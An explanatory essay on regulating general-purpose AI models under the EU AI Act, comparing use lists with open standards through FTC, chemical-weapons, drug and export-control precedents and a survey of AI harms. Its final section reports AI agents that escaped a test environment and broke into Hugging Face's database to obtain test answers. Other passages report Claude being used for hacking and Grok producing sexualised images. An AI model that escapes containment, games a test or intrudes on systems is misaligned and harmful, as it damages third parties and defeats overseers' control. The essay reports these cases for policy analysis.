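# Regulating general-purpose AI models when their uses cannot be listed in advance

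## What is a general-purpose model, and who answers for its uses?

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are well-known examples. Much of the law on artificial intelligence developed around software made for one job, so it tends to list specific uses, banning some and allowing others on conditions. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has both kinds of list. To write such a list, legislators have to know beforehand which uses will do harm. Whether anyone can know that about a general-purpose model depends a good deal on how developers make these models and how many parties handle a model before it reaches a user.

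### One task or many

To build a program that scores CVs, its maker collects several thousand old applications, each marked with the outcome the employer cares about (hired or not, say), and trains the program to reproduce those marks. The program then gives each new CV a numerical score. The maker tests it by holding back some of the old applications from training and comparing the program's scores for them with the known outcomes. The program cannot write a poem or explain a rash. It is also fairly easy to see what can go wrong, such as the program ranking women or disabled people too low. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a worked example of such a tool, which produces rankings ("top 5 candidates") or labels applicants a high or low fit. The Commission, the EU's executive, counts the tool as high-risk even though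 recruiters can overrule it, because the rankings are a primary input to the decision.

A chatbot given the same CVs and a job description will rank them too. It will also write code or answer a question about chest pain, although its developer did not build it specifically for hiring or medical advice.

A language model can serve many purposes because of how it is trained. The developer takes a large body of text that nobody has marked up, hides words in it, and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that make it up) until the model gets better at supplying the missing words. This is called "self-supervision" because the text provides both the question and the answer. The training isn't directed at any particular use, such as hiring or medicine, but the hidden word may fall in the middle of a computer program or after "the doctor stopped the patient's". A model that predicts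 well in all these places must have parameters that capture a great deal about programs and drugs. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues more cautiously that, whether or not a model represents "meaning", it ends up with an internal representation of words that is useful for tasks on which nobody specifically trained it.

Developers learn what a model can do largely by testing it after training, and testing does not always settle the question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. This uncertainty does not prove that the models were dangerous, but it is a problem for anyone trying to list their uses.

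One model can be turned into many products by prompting or fine-tuning, whereas with task-specific software a new task usually requires a new program. Prompting means giving the model instructions in ordinary words along with the request, such as "You are a recruitment assistant; score each CV from 1 to 10", and it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning means training the finished model a little further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which adjusts the parameters for a particular job. A company can fine-tune a model without knowing how the developer built it, and the developer may not know what the company wants it for.

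The AI Act defines a general-purpose model in a similar way, as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and suitable for integration into a variety of other products (European Commission, *Article 3*). In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission concluded that it was "not feasible" to list precisely which capabilities and tasks would qualify. It instead uses a rule of thumb that a model counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The rule has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition even if its training took ten times that computation. The Commission therefore had trouble listing tasks even when defining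 the models, before any question of harm came up.

### Following one request

People use AI systems, which run on models. A system adds an interface, standing instructions, filters and perhaps a connection to a company's files to the model. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a system is machine-based, has some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as content or decisions. ChatGPT is a system, and it runs on OpenAI's GPT models. The distinction matters legally because the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses apply to systems, while a separate chapter deals with general-purpose models.

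Suppose a recruiter at a haulage firm uses a hiring tool to rank forty applicants for depot manager. A software company built the tool on a model made by a separate developer. The software company's servers add the forty CVs and its engineers' instructions to the recruiter's request, then send everything to the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program calls on another. The model runs on the developer's machines and generates a ranking with reasons, which the tool displays as a table. The recruiter invites the top five. The developer may never learn that the haulage firm exists. If the developer had published the model's parameters, making it an open-weight model, the software company could run everything on its own machines, and the developer would not even receive the request.

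The AI Act uses "provider" for two of these parties. A provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, for money or free. The organisation that built the model is therefore a provider, but "developer" is a clearer name for it. The software company is the provider of the hiring system, and the Act's term for a company that integrates a model in this way is "downstream provider". The haulage firm is the deployer, since it is "using an AI system under its authority", and the recruiter acts on its behalf. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers, so an applicant who gets a chatbot to polish a CV at home has none of a deployer's duties.

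According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models, the developer must give the software company documentation that covers the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy and the technical requirements for integration. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence may be exempt, unless the model is among the most capable. The software company answers for the hiring tool as a high-risk system. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, fine-tuning the model makes the company its provider as well only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original training. If the original training took 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than a training run on a few thousand CVs would use. The haulage firm must assign competent people to oversee the tool.

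Most of these high-risk duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that became law in July 2026, moved the start date for listed uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

### Whose purpose is it?

Whether a system is high-risk depends heavily on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents are the evidence of that purpose. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose which "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. If the haulage firm used its hiring tool to decide which of its own drivers to lay off, the software company could well have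 foreseen this. The two terms work well for a product with a stated job, but when a supplier advertises an assistant for everything, there is no obvious point where intended purpose ends and misuse begins.

The recruiter might instead paste the forty CVs straight into a general chatbot, with no software company involved. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the Act to mean that the user, by determining the specific use, defines the intended purpose and may therefore take on a provider's obligations. The European Commission's draft guidelines would often place responsibility on the supplier instead. If the supplier presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the intended purpose and the system is high-risk from the start. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help a supplier whose marketing promotes it. The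 Commission's reading fits the definition of intended purpose better, because that definition depends on what the provider intends and publishes. But the guidelines are still a draft and will not be binding even when final, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

Responsibility can also pass to someone else after the sale. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider, and the original supplier stops being the provider of that specific system. The original supplier must then cooperate by handing over documentation, disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, a haulage firm that repurposed the system could have a provider's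 duties without any means of inspecting it.

### Four differences that matter to regulators

Wang and colleagues, who come from law and computer science, compare general-purpose AI with task-specific AI and find four differences that call for different policy.

General-purpose AI is a poor category to regulate because its uses raise such different worries. Programs that screen job applicants, borrowers or tenants all help someone make a decision, so they raise the same worries about fairness, transparency and accountability. One statute can address them together, and Colorado passed such a law in 2024. A general-purpose model can do the same screening, but it can also write children's stories, which may contain unsuitable material, draft legal documents, which may contain invented facts or leak confidences, and produce code, which may have security holes. These uses share little more than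 the size of the model and the computation behind it. Wang and colleagues therefore prefer to regulate uses, and to reserve technical proxies such as computation for narrow circumstances.

General-purpose models are also harder to evaluate. A test of the CV scorer has an obvious target and a bounded set of inputs, and a second tester can reproduce the result. With a general-purpose model, testers fall back on measuring broad abilities such as reasoning, typically with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. A good score on those questions is weak evidence that the model can rank depot managers well. Prompting and fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour markedly, even on what looks like the same task, so a test before release covers only a few of the ways people will use the model.

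General-purpose AI raises issues in areas of law that task-specific AI hardly touched. A CV scorer produces only a number, but a model that generates text, pictures and voices can reproduce a copyrighted work, libel someone or imitate a relative on the telephone. It may also make knowledge about chemical or biological weapons easier to obtain. Each of these areas has its own doctrines and experts. Copyright lawyers have spent decades on authorship and fair use, whereas controlling such weapons relies on taking precautions under uncertainty. Wang and colleagues doubt that a single AI policy could deal adequately with both.

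Finally, the supply chain is long, which most directly affects who is responsible for what. The maker of a CV scorer often works alongside the employer and knows what the tool is for. The developer of a general-purpose model does neither, and in most cases legal liability extends only to foreseeable harm. This is why people are generally reluctant to hold the makers of all-purpose tools responsible for how others use them. For example, courts don't blame the inventor of the telephone for crimes planned over the phone. Under American product law, a component supplier is liable if, for example, the part itself was defective or the supplier played a substantial role in building it into the product. But this doctrine assumes that the part can still be distinguished from the whole, which a court may find very hard after fine-tuning. Assigning responsibility is also harder across national borders,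 since a company can train a model in one country and anyone can adapt it in another.

Wang and colleagues still think developers should bear some responsibility, because developers are few, control the core components, and have everyone further down the chain depending on them. The argument that developers cannot foresee how their models will be used is also weaker than it seems. The paper's own examples of what people do with general-purpose models include hiring, lending and legal drafting, so developers can hardly claim that those uses are unforeseeable. Wang and colleagues note that a developer can sometimes predict the general domain of a use, but probably not the specific outcome.

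### Four ways to regulate

Legislators have adopted or proposed four broad approaches.

A *use list* names applications and either bans them (a prohibited-use list) or allows them with extra obligations (a high-risk list). For example, Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

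A *capability threshold* attaches obligations to a model once it reaches a certain level of ability, regardless of how it is used. Under the AI Act, developers of models that match the most advanced ones have extra duties to deal with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to such models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

A *duty of care* requires the developer to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm but does not list the steps or the harms. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers to assess before release whether a model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling "critical harm".

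A *deployment-context obligation* depends on where somebody uses an AI system and for what purpose, and it usually falls on the deployer. For instance, Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

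## What does a list of prohibited uses assume?

A prohibited-use list can protect people by itself only if five conditions hold. Any one of them can fail while the other four hold.

1. *Someone can think of the harmful use in advance.* The product at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. R. F. Keppel & Bro., Inc* (1934) was a box of 120 penny sweets, four of which had a cent hidden in the wrapper. A child who bought one was also placing a small bet. One sentence of law could have stopped this, and inspectors would have had no trouble finding the manufacturers, but somebody had to think of it first.

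2. *The law can describe the use in words that catch the harm and spare lawful uses.* Nobody defends fake customer reviews. But a ban on AI tools that write reviews also stops an honest hotel guest who wants help with a first draft. A ban on tools that write *false* reviews gives the toolmaker little to go on, since it cannot tell whether the guest ever stayed at the hotel.

3. *The law can add the use before the harm spreads.* Mephedrone, a stimulant, became popular in Britain in 2009. Chemists could name the molecule exactly, and websites sold it openly to British buyers, but the government did not ban it until April 2010.

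4. *A person within the law's reach chooses the use.* A caller who clones a daughter's voice to get money out of her father is committing fraud, which is already a crime. The caller may live abroad and run an open-weight model at home, where neither the father's police nor the developer can do much. Sometimes no person chooses the harmful step at all, as when an AI system deletes files that nobody told it to touch.

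5. *The harm arises from a use.* A hospital that has a model summarise patients' notes is using it for a good purpose, but a summary may leave out an allergy. Banning such summaries would prevent the error only by giving up the benefit. A high-risk list does better here, because it can require testing and human checks for the uses it names. It is no help if a thief copies a model's parameters before anyone has used the model.

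Careful drafting and a quick amendment procedure make a list less likely to miss a use, describe it badly or add it late. They don't help with the caller abroad or the missing allergy. A vaguer law does not necessarily help either, since a duty to "act reasonably" is no easier to enforce against someone the police cannot find. So the case for replacing lists with open-ended duties depends a good deal on who would owe them.

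### Rules and standards

Lawyers would call most lists of prohibited uses rules, and a phrase such as "act reasonably" a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) treats the difference as one of timing: legislators work out what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or an agency works out what a standard requires afterwards. "Do not drive faster than 50 km/h" is a rule, and someone had to study roads and accidents to choose the number. "Do not drive at an unreasonable speed" is a standard. It is quick to write, but drivers have to guess what it means on a wet night, and a court has to decide when a case comes up.

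A rule therefore usually costs more to create, and a standard costs more to apply. Suppose a rule costs *R* to write and *r* each time someone applies it, while a standard costs *S* to write and *s* to apply. Over *n* occasions the rule costs *R + nr* and the standard costs *S + ns*. The rule is cheaper when

*n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the rule costs £2 million to write and £1,000 each time it is applied, while the standard costs £200,000 to write and £10,000 each time it is applied. The rule costs £1.8 million more to write but saves £9,000 per application, so it pays for itself after 200 applications. These include every time a business asks its lawyers what it may do, so *n* can be large even if nobody goes to court.

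Whether a rule is worth writing in advance depends on how often the *same* conduct recurs. Employers screen job applicants all the time, so it is worth settling beforehand what they must do. A general-purpose model may answer a billion requests a day, but that volume does not make a rule worthwhile for a use that occurs twice a year. On cost alone, one would expect lists to suit the common uses of these models and standards to suit the rare ones.

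Kaplow also separates the timing of a law from its level of detail. A speed limit can vary with the weather, the road and the vehicle, and a list of AI uses can have exceptions for research or accessibility. Legislators willing to do the extra work can therefore address the common complaint that rules are blunt, catching harmless conduct and missing harmful conduct. But they cannot refine a list to cover a use they know nothing about, which is a much stronger objection to lists than bluntness.

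### The case for lists

A list tells people what is prohibited. Kaplow's analysis implies that people are more likely to do what the law wants when they can easily find out what that is, and a small software company can read a list of banned uses in an afternoon. Rohit Chopra (2018), then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition and consumer protection agency, complained that businesses have to piece competition law together from the opinions of hundreds of judges, each ruling on different facts. He quoted an earlier commissioner's view that deciding case by case may be "too slow and cumbersome" to produce clear standards.

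Lists are also easy to enforce, because officials do not have to prove again in each case that the listed conduct does more harm than good. American consumer law has a similar shortcut. The FTC can act against practices that are "unfair or deceptive", and J. Howard Beales, a former director of its consumer protection bureau, describes deception as a shortcut because the agency presumes that a false claim that matters to buyers has no benefit worth weighing. To prove unfairness, the agency has to weigh the harm against the benefits, as it did with International Harvester, whose tractors could spray out fuel and catch fire. Fewer than 0.001% of the tractors had such accidents, so the FTC did not treat the company's silence about the danger as deception. It still found the silence unfair, because the injuries were serious, a warning would have cost very little, and owners had no other way to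 learn of the danger.

Banning false advertising is safe because lies to customers rarely do them any good. Banning a tool that has both good and bad uses is riskier, since the ban may prevent more good than harm.

Finally, a list limits what officials can do. Beales recalls that Michael Pertschuk, who chaired the FTC in the late 1970s, thought the agency could use its power over unfair practices to punish tax cheats and polluters and to regulate the employment of illegal immigrants. An official working from a list of banned sales practices could not have suggested this. Such limits matter more as penalties rise, since few people would accept a prison sentence for something nobody had told them was a crime.

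### Congress declines to define unfairness

The US Congress considered listing unfair practices in the law when it created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914, but decided against it. A manufacturers' representative had told the Senate committee in charge that, after writing twenty unfair practices into the law, "it would be quite possible to invent others". The House members of the conference committee, which reconciled the two chambers' bills, wrote in their report of 4 September that "there is no limit to human inventiveness in this field", and that if Congress banned every known unfair practice it would at once have to begin again. They also doubted that any definition could fit every kind of business in every part of the country, because a practice that does harm in some circumstances may do good in others. This second argument is about how to word a prohibition, so it would apply even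 if a legislature could foresee every practice.

The committee chose the phrase "unfair methods of competition" because courts had already given "unfair competition" a narrow meaning. The Senate agreed to the conference report by 43 votes to 5, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. In October, Congress also passed the Clayton Act, which lists particular practices such as price discrimination and interlocking directorates (the same person sitting on the boards of competing companies). Congress therefore used a list for the practices it knew about and an open phrase for the rest.

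There is still dispute over how much power Congress meant to give the FTC. Gregory Werden argues in *Unfair Methods of Competition under Section 5 of the FTC Act* that legislators knew they could not constitutionally delegate unlimited policymaking, and gave the agency modest, narrowly targeted powers.

The courts took a while to settle what the phrase meant. In *FTC v. Gratz* (1920), the Supreme Court held that courts would ultimately decide its meaning, and that it did not cover practices nobody had previously thought immoral. That came close to reducing the open standard to a list of practices already considered wrong. The Court went the other way in the case about the sweets. About forty manufacturers sold such boxes, and Keppel argued that it had deceived nobody and that its rivals were free to copy it. The Court replied that the boxes exploited children and forced honest competitors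 to either abandon their scruples or lose business. "New or different practices must be considered as they arise," it said, though it added that this did not allow the FTC to ban anything it found unethical.

In Beales's account the agency later overreached. From 1972 it relied on a test that could make a practice unfair just because it was immoral or offended public policy. It used this test to propose rules that included a ban on all advertising directed at children. The *Washington Post* called it the "National Nanny", and Congress at one point cut off its funding and closed it for several days. Beales has a side in this argument, and the businesses that stood to lose from the rules did much to organise the backlash. Still, the agency itself adopted a narrower test in 1980. Under that test, a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid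 and that its benefits do not outweigh. In 1994, eighty years after passing the statute, Congress amended it to include this test, which defines unfairness by the harm a practice does rather than by naming practices.

Even the narrower test covered conduct that few people would have thought to list. In 1980 the pest control company Orkin raised the annual fee on 207,000 contracts that had promised customers a fixed price for life. Each customer lost only about $7 a year, but the company took in more than $7.5 million. Orkin had not lied to customers when they signed, so the FTC could not call it deception, but it found the increase unfair in 1986, six years after Orkin imposed it.

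The same test has produced opposite results for an AI product. Rytr sells a writing assistant whose features included generating customer reviews. In December 2024 the FTC approved a settlement that barred the company from offering any service for generating them. The agency cancelled the settlement on 22 December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025), after a change of president. According to the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the original complaint showed that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, but never alleged that anyone had published a false one. The complaint had also conceded that the tool could give an honest customer an editable first draft. On the evidence of harm, the later decision seems stronger. But the order also relied on the White House's AI Action Plan, and neither the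 product nor the statute had changed, so a company looking to the FTC for what "unfair" means for writing tools would have got different answers in 2024 and 2025.

Rytr also shows where the comparison with 1914 fails. Keppel designed the bet and packed it into every box, so the harm was part of the product. A writing tool does harm only if a customer uses it to deceive people, and its maker may not know which customers do. The FTC can act against a supplier that knows, or has reason to know, that a buyer will break the law. That standard works for a supplier with a few dozen business customers, but it is much harder to apply to a developer with millions of users and no record of what they did with the text.

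### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemicals by purpose and also lists specific chemicals. Under Article II, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds it in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion, a term unrelated to general-purpose AI. The rule is needed because an outright ban on chlorine or phosgene would stop a good deal of ordinary manufacturing, and it also covers toxic chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

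The treaty's lists, called schedules, instead identify the chemicals that governments must declare, that inspectors must check and that are subject to trade restrictions. The *Annex on Chemicals* sets out the criteria governments must consider before adding a chemical to Schedule 1, the strictest list. One is whether the chemical's structure closely resembles that of one already on the list, so a chemical can be added before anybody has used it as a weapon.

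In practice, the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, have grown slowly. The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, but they were not on the schedules in March 2018, when attackers used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed listing them that October, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), and the member states agreed on 27 November 2019. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia objected until the others accepted additions of its own. This first change to the schedules took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

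Using Novichok as a weapon was illegal even before it was listed, because the general purpose criterion already covered it. Listing it brought it under the inspection regime, and HSToday reports that the United States and its allies wanted it listed for this reason. The criterion alone does not put inspectors in factories or stop a government that is willing to break the treaty. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force dropped chlorine, which is not on any of the schedules, on the town of Saraqib in February 2018, more than four years after Syria joined the treaty.

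A purpose test for AI would lack the evidence that makes the Convention's test workable. An inspector who finds forty tonnes of a precursor at a plant that needs two has good reason to ask questions. With an AI model there is no quantity to check, and the same copy can help both a chemistry teacher and a would-be poisoner. Purpose also has a different meaning in the two laws. The Convention's test depends on what the holder of the chemical actually intends, whereas the AI Act's intended purpose is the one the supplier states. Even a truthful statement from the supplier doesn't show what a particular user intends.

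### The UK's ban on psychoactive effects

Britain tried for years to keep a list of banned drugs up to date against people deliberately working around it. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 lists controlled drugs by name and by chemical family. In the 2000s manufacturers began altering molecules just enough that the list no longer covered them, and shops sold the results as "legal highs". After the government banned mephedrone, sellers moved on to another stimulant, naphyrone, which it banned in July 2010. In 2011 Parliament gave ministers the power to ban substances temporarily, for up to a year, but new ones kept appearing.

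The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 instead makes it an offence to produce, supply or import any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect" if people are likely to take it for that effect. This definition would include coffee and beer, so the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, tobacco, food, medicines and drugs already controlled by the 1971 Act. Parliament still had to write a list, but of what to allow. This was sensible because lawful psychoactive products are few and familiar, while the possible unlawful ones are practically endless.

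The wording still caused problems. Before the Act came into force, the government's scientific advisers said that it did not cover "poppers" because they affect the brain only indirectly. In 2017, prosecutions over nitrous oxide (laughing gas) collapsed because the gas is also a medicine. The Court of Appeal later ruled that canisters sold for fun were not medicines.

The Home Office reviewed the Act in November 2018 and found that open sale had largely ended. The share of adults aged 16 to 59 in England and Wales who had used a new psychoactive substance in the past year fell from 0.7% in 2015–16 to 0.4% in 2016–17, though a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the fall was due to the Act. Street dealers had taken over some of the supply, new substances continued to appear, and the use of synthetic cannabinoids remained high among prisoners and homeless people. Roughly as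 one would expect, the Act worked well against shops, which have an address and a business to lose, and less well against dealers, who are harder to reach.

The government also kept listing drugs. It moved a further group of synthetic cannabinoids onto the 1971 Act's list in December 2016 and added nitrous oxide in November 2023. Listing a drug makes possession punishable outside prison, which the 2016 Act does not.

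A blanket ban with exemptions would work badly for general-purpose models. A laboratory can test whether a substance acts on the nervous system, and Parliament was content to see most products with that effect disappear. No comparable test identifies the harmful uses of a model, and most of its uses are harmless. If legislators banned everything with an "AI effect" and exempted the good uses, they would have to list those uses, and that list would be at least as long as the list of prohibited uses they were trying to avoid.

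### Export control and what the seller knows

Export control also combines a list with a general clause, but the clause depends on what the seller knows. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation has a long annex of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and exporters need a licence to send them outside the EU. Anyone who wanted to build a missile could try to avoid the annex by buying pumps or electronics just below its technical limits. Article 4, known as a catch-all clause, therefore requires a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities tell the exporter that it is or may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for certain military uses. An exporter who already knows of such a purpose must report it and wait for a decision.

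American law has similar clauses, and official guidance warns exporters not to "self-blind" by avoiding information about a customer. Without that warning, companies would have a reason not to ask, because the clauses depend on what they know.

A catch-all can work very quickly. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department used letters to a handful of companies to require licences for chip-design software going to China, much of which had not needed them before. It lifted the requirement in early July as part of a trade deal. No legislature could have amended a list that quickly. But the companies had almost no notice, and the decision to lift the requirement didn't rest on a finding that the software was safe. Lists give companies notice and limit officials' discretion, and this catch-all largely lacked both advantages.

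The comparison with AI is strongest for a developer that sells access to businesses through an API, because it has named customers, can ask what they are building, and can cut them off. The comparison is weaker for a public chatbot, since people can open an account in minutes and may reveal what they want only halfway through a conversation. For an open-weight model, there may be no sale and no customer. American export rules generally do not apply to software that anyone can freely download, so a clause that depends on knowing the buyer would rarely apply.

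## Which harms were foreseen, and which were not?

A list of banned uses can include only uses that somebody has thought of, and it helps only with harms that come from uses. Both conditions can be tested with three dates for each harm: when somebody publicly warned of it, when it first happened on a large scale, and when, if ever, EU legislators named it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out, and the final Act dates from June 2024.

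### Sexual images without consent

In late 2017 a Reddit user calling himself "deepfakes" posted videos that put film stars' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. Cole (2017), in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We’re All F**ked*, reported on one of the videos that December and warned how easy such fakes were becoming to make. By mid-January other users had built a simple app for making them, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (2019) described creators targeting ordinary women with photographs taken from the web.

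Later in 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic (Croft, 2019, *From Porn to Scams, Deepfakes Are Becoming a Big Racket*). The pornographic videos all showed women, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. Deeptrace also described an app that "stripped" clothed women in photographs. The app's creators had taken it offline, but other people kept repackaging it, and Deeptrace expected it to keep spreading.

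Article 52 of the 2021 proposal covered deepfakes, but it only required people who made them to disclose that the content was artificial. The 2024 Act took much the same approach. A separate 2024 EU directive on violence against women told member states to make it a crime, by June 2027, to publish sexually explicit deepfakes of people without their consent. EU legislators therefore knew enough about this harm to criminalise it, but they did not ban the tools used to make the images.

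Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On X, the social network xAI owns, users can ask Grok's account to alter a photograph, and it posts the result publicly. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the total were sexualised images of women.

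The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated the number of sexualised images at just over three million, including more than 23,000 of children. It extrapolated the figure for children from 101 pictures in a sample of 20,000. The group counted swimwear and underwear as sexual, so its total includes images that are not nudes. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined a separate set of about 20,000 images and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. The two estimates in the millions are far larger than earlier figures for such material. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for it, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

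A label would not have helped these women, because the pictures appeared on Grok's own account and everyone could already see that an AI had made them. X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January and later stopped the account from accepting requests for bikini pictures. The EU added a ban to the AI Act later in 2026. The early warnings were right about the harm and the victims, but they were mostly about obscure websites and rogue apps, not a well-known company's general chatbot.

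### Emotional reliance and self-harm

Warnings about chatbots date back to at least the 1970s. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program called ELIZA in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled his secretary asking him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. He warned that even short exposure to such a simple program could induce delusional thinking in normal people. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, lists 21 risks of modern models, including people relying too heavily on systems that seem human.

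In 2023 newspapers reported that a Belgian man had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them worse, since people in distress will talk to whatever is available. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people in 2025 and found that heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how much to use it, so the loneliness may have come first.

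Neither the EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act nor the final 2024 Act named emotional reliance on chatbots. The proposal banned systems that distort people's behaviour by subliminal means, or that exploit weaknesses due to age or disability, where this is likely to cause harm. It also required that users be told when they are talking to a machine. The 2024 Act extended the ban to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". If someone talks to a chatbot every night for six months and it is merely agreeable, it does not clearly break any of these rules.

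Even someone who had read Weizenbaum would have struggled to write a better entry on dependence, because the user chooses to chat or to get help with homework, and the dependence develops later. Some US states now have laws on companion chatbots, but a teenager can come to rely on a general assistant that nobody sells as a companion.

### Fraud, hacking and biological weapons

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) warned that criminals would use synthetic speech to impersonate people and commit fraud, and that attackers would use AI to do much of the work of hacking.

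The first prediction seemed to come true within about a year. Criminals reportedly imitated a chief executive's voice to get a company to transfer $243,000, although Deeptrace cautioned that nobody had produced concrete evidence that the audio in such cases was synthetic. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with imitations of his colleagues. Total losses are hard to estimate because victims of phone calls rarely have a recording to analyse. Both EU texts covered cloned voices through the labelling rule for deepfakes, but fraudsters will ignore that rule. Legislators arguably had little reason to go further, since fraud was already a crime.

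AI-run hacking took longer. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. By the company's own estimate, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The 2021 proposal treated cybersecurity only as a quality that high-risk systems should have. The 2024 Act does mention offensive cyber capabilities, in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, as one of the risks posed by the most capable general-purpose models. (A recital explains a law's purpose and does not itself create duties.)

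Recital 110 also names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which the 2021 proposal had left out. Prominent warnings about language models and biology date from 2023. That year, Soice and colleagues at MIT reported on a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots about possible pandemic agents. The researchers concluded that the answers could give more people access to dangerous knowledge. No large-scale attack relying on a general-purpose model is publicly known. Legislators therefore named this danger before it had done visible harm, but they did not do the same for sexual images.

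Shortly before its enforcement powers over these models began, the Commission described the systemic risks as nuclear, chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026). This is also a list, but it names dangers a developer has to assess and bans no application. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*, which tested the Act against malicious uses of AI, judged its coverage uneven.

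### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, found an AI agent inside its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent was running on OpenAI's models. OpenAI staff had been measuring how well the models could hack, using versions that were less likely than usual to refuse such tasks. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but they got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its production database to get them. Hugging Face dated the hacking to between 9 and 13 July and counted more than 17,600 actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.

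OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test. One of the models was a research prototype that the company never intended to release and has since deactivated. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed stronger containment and monitoring. It published a technical report on 26 August, and two independent research groups published theirs the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). By then Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during testing.

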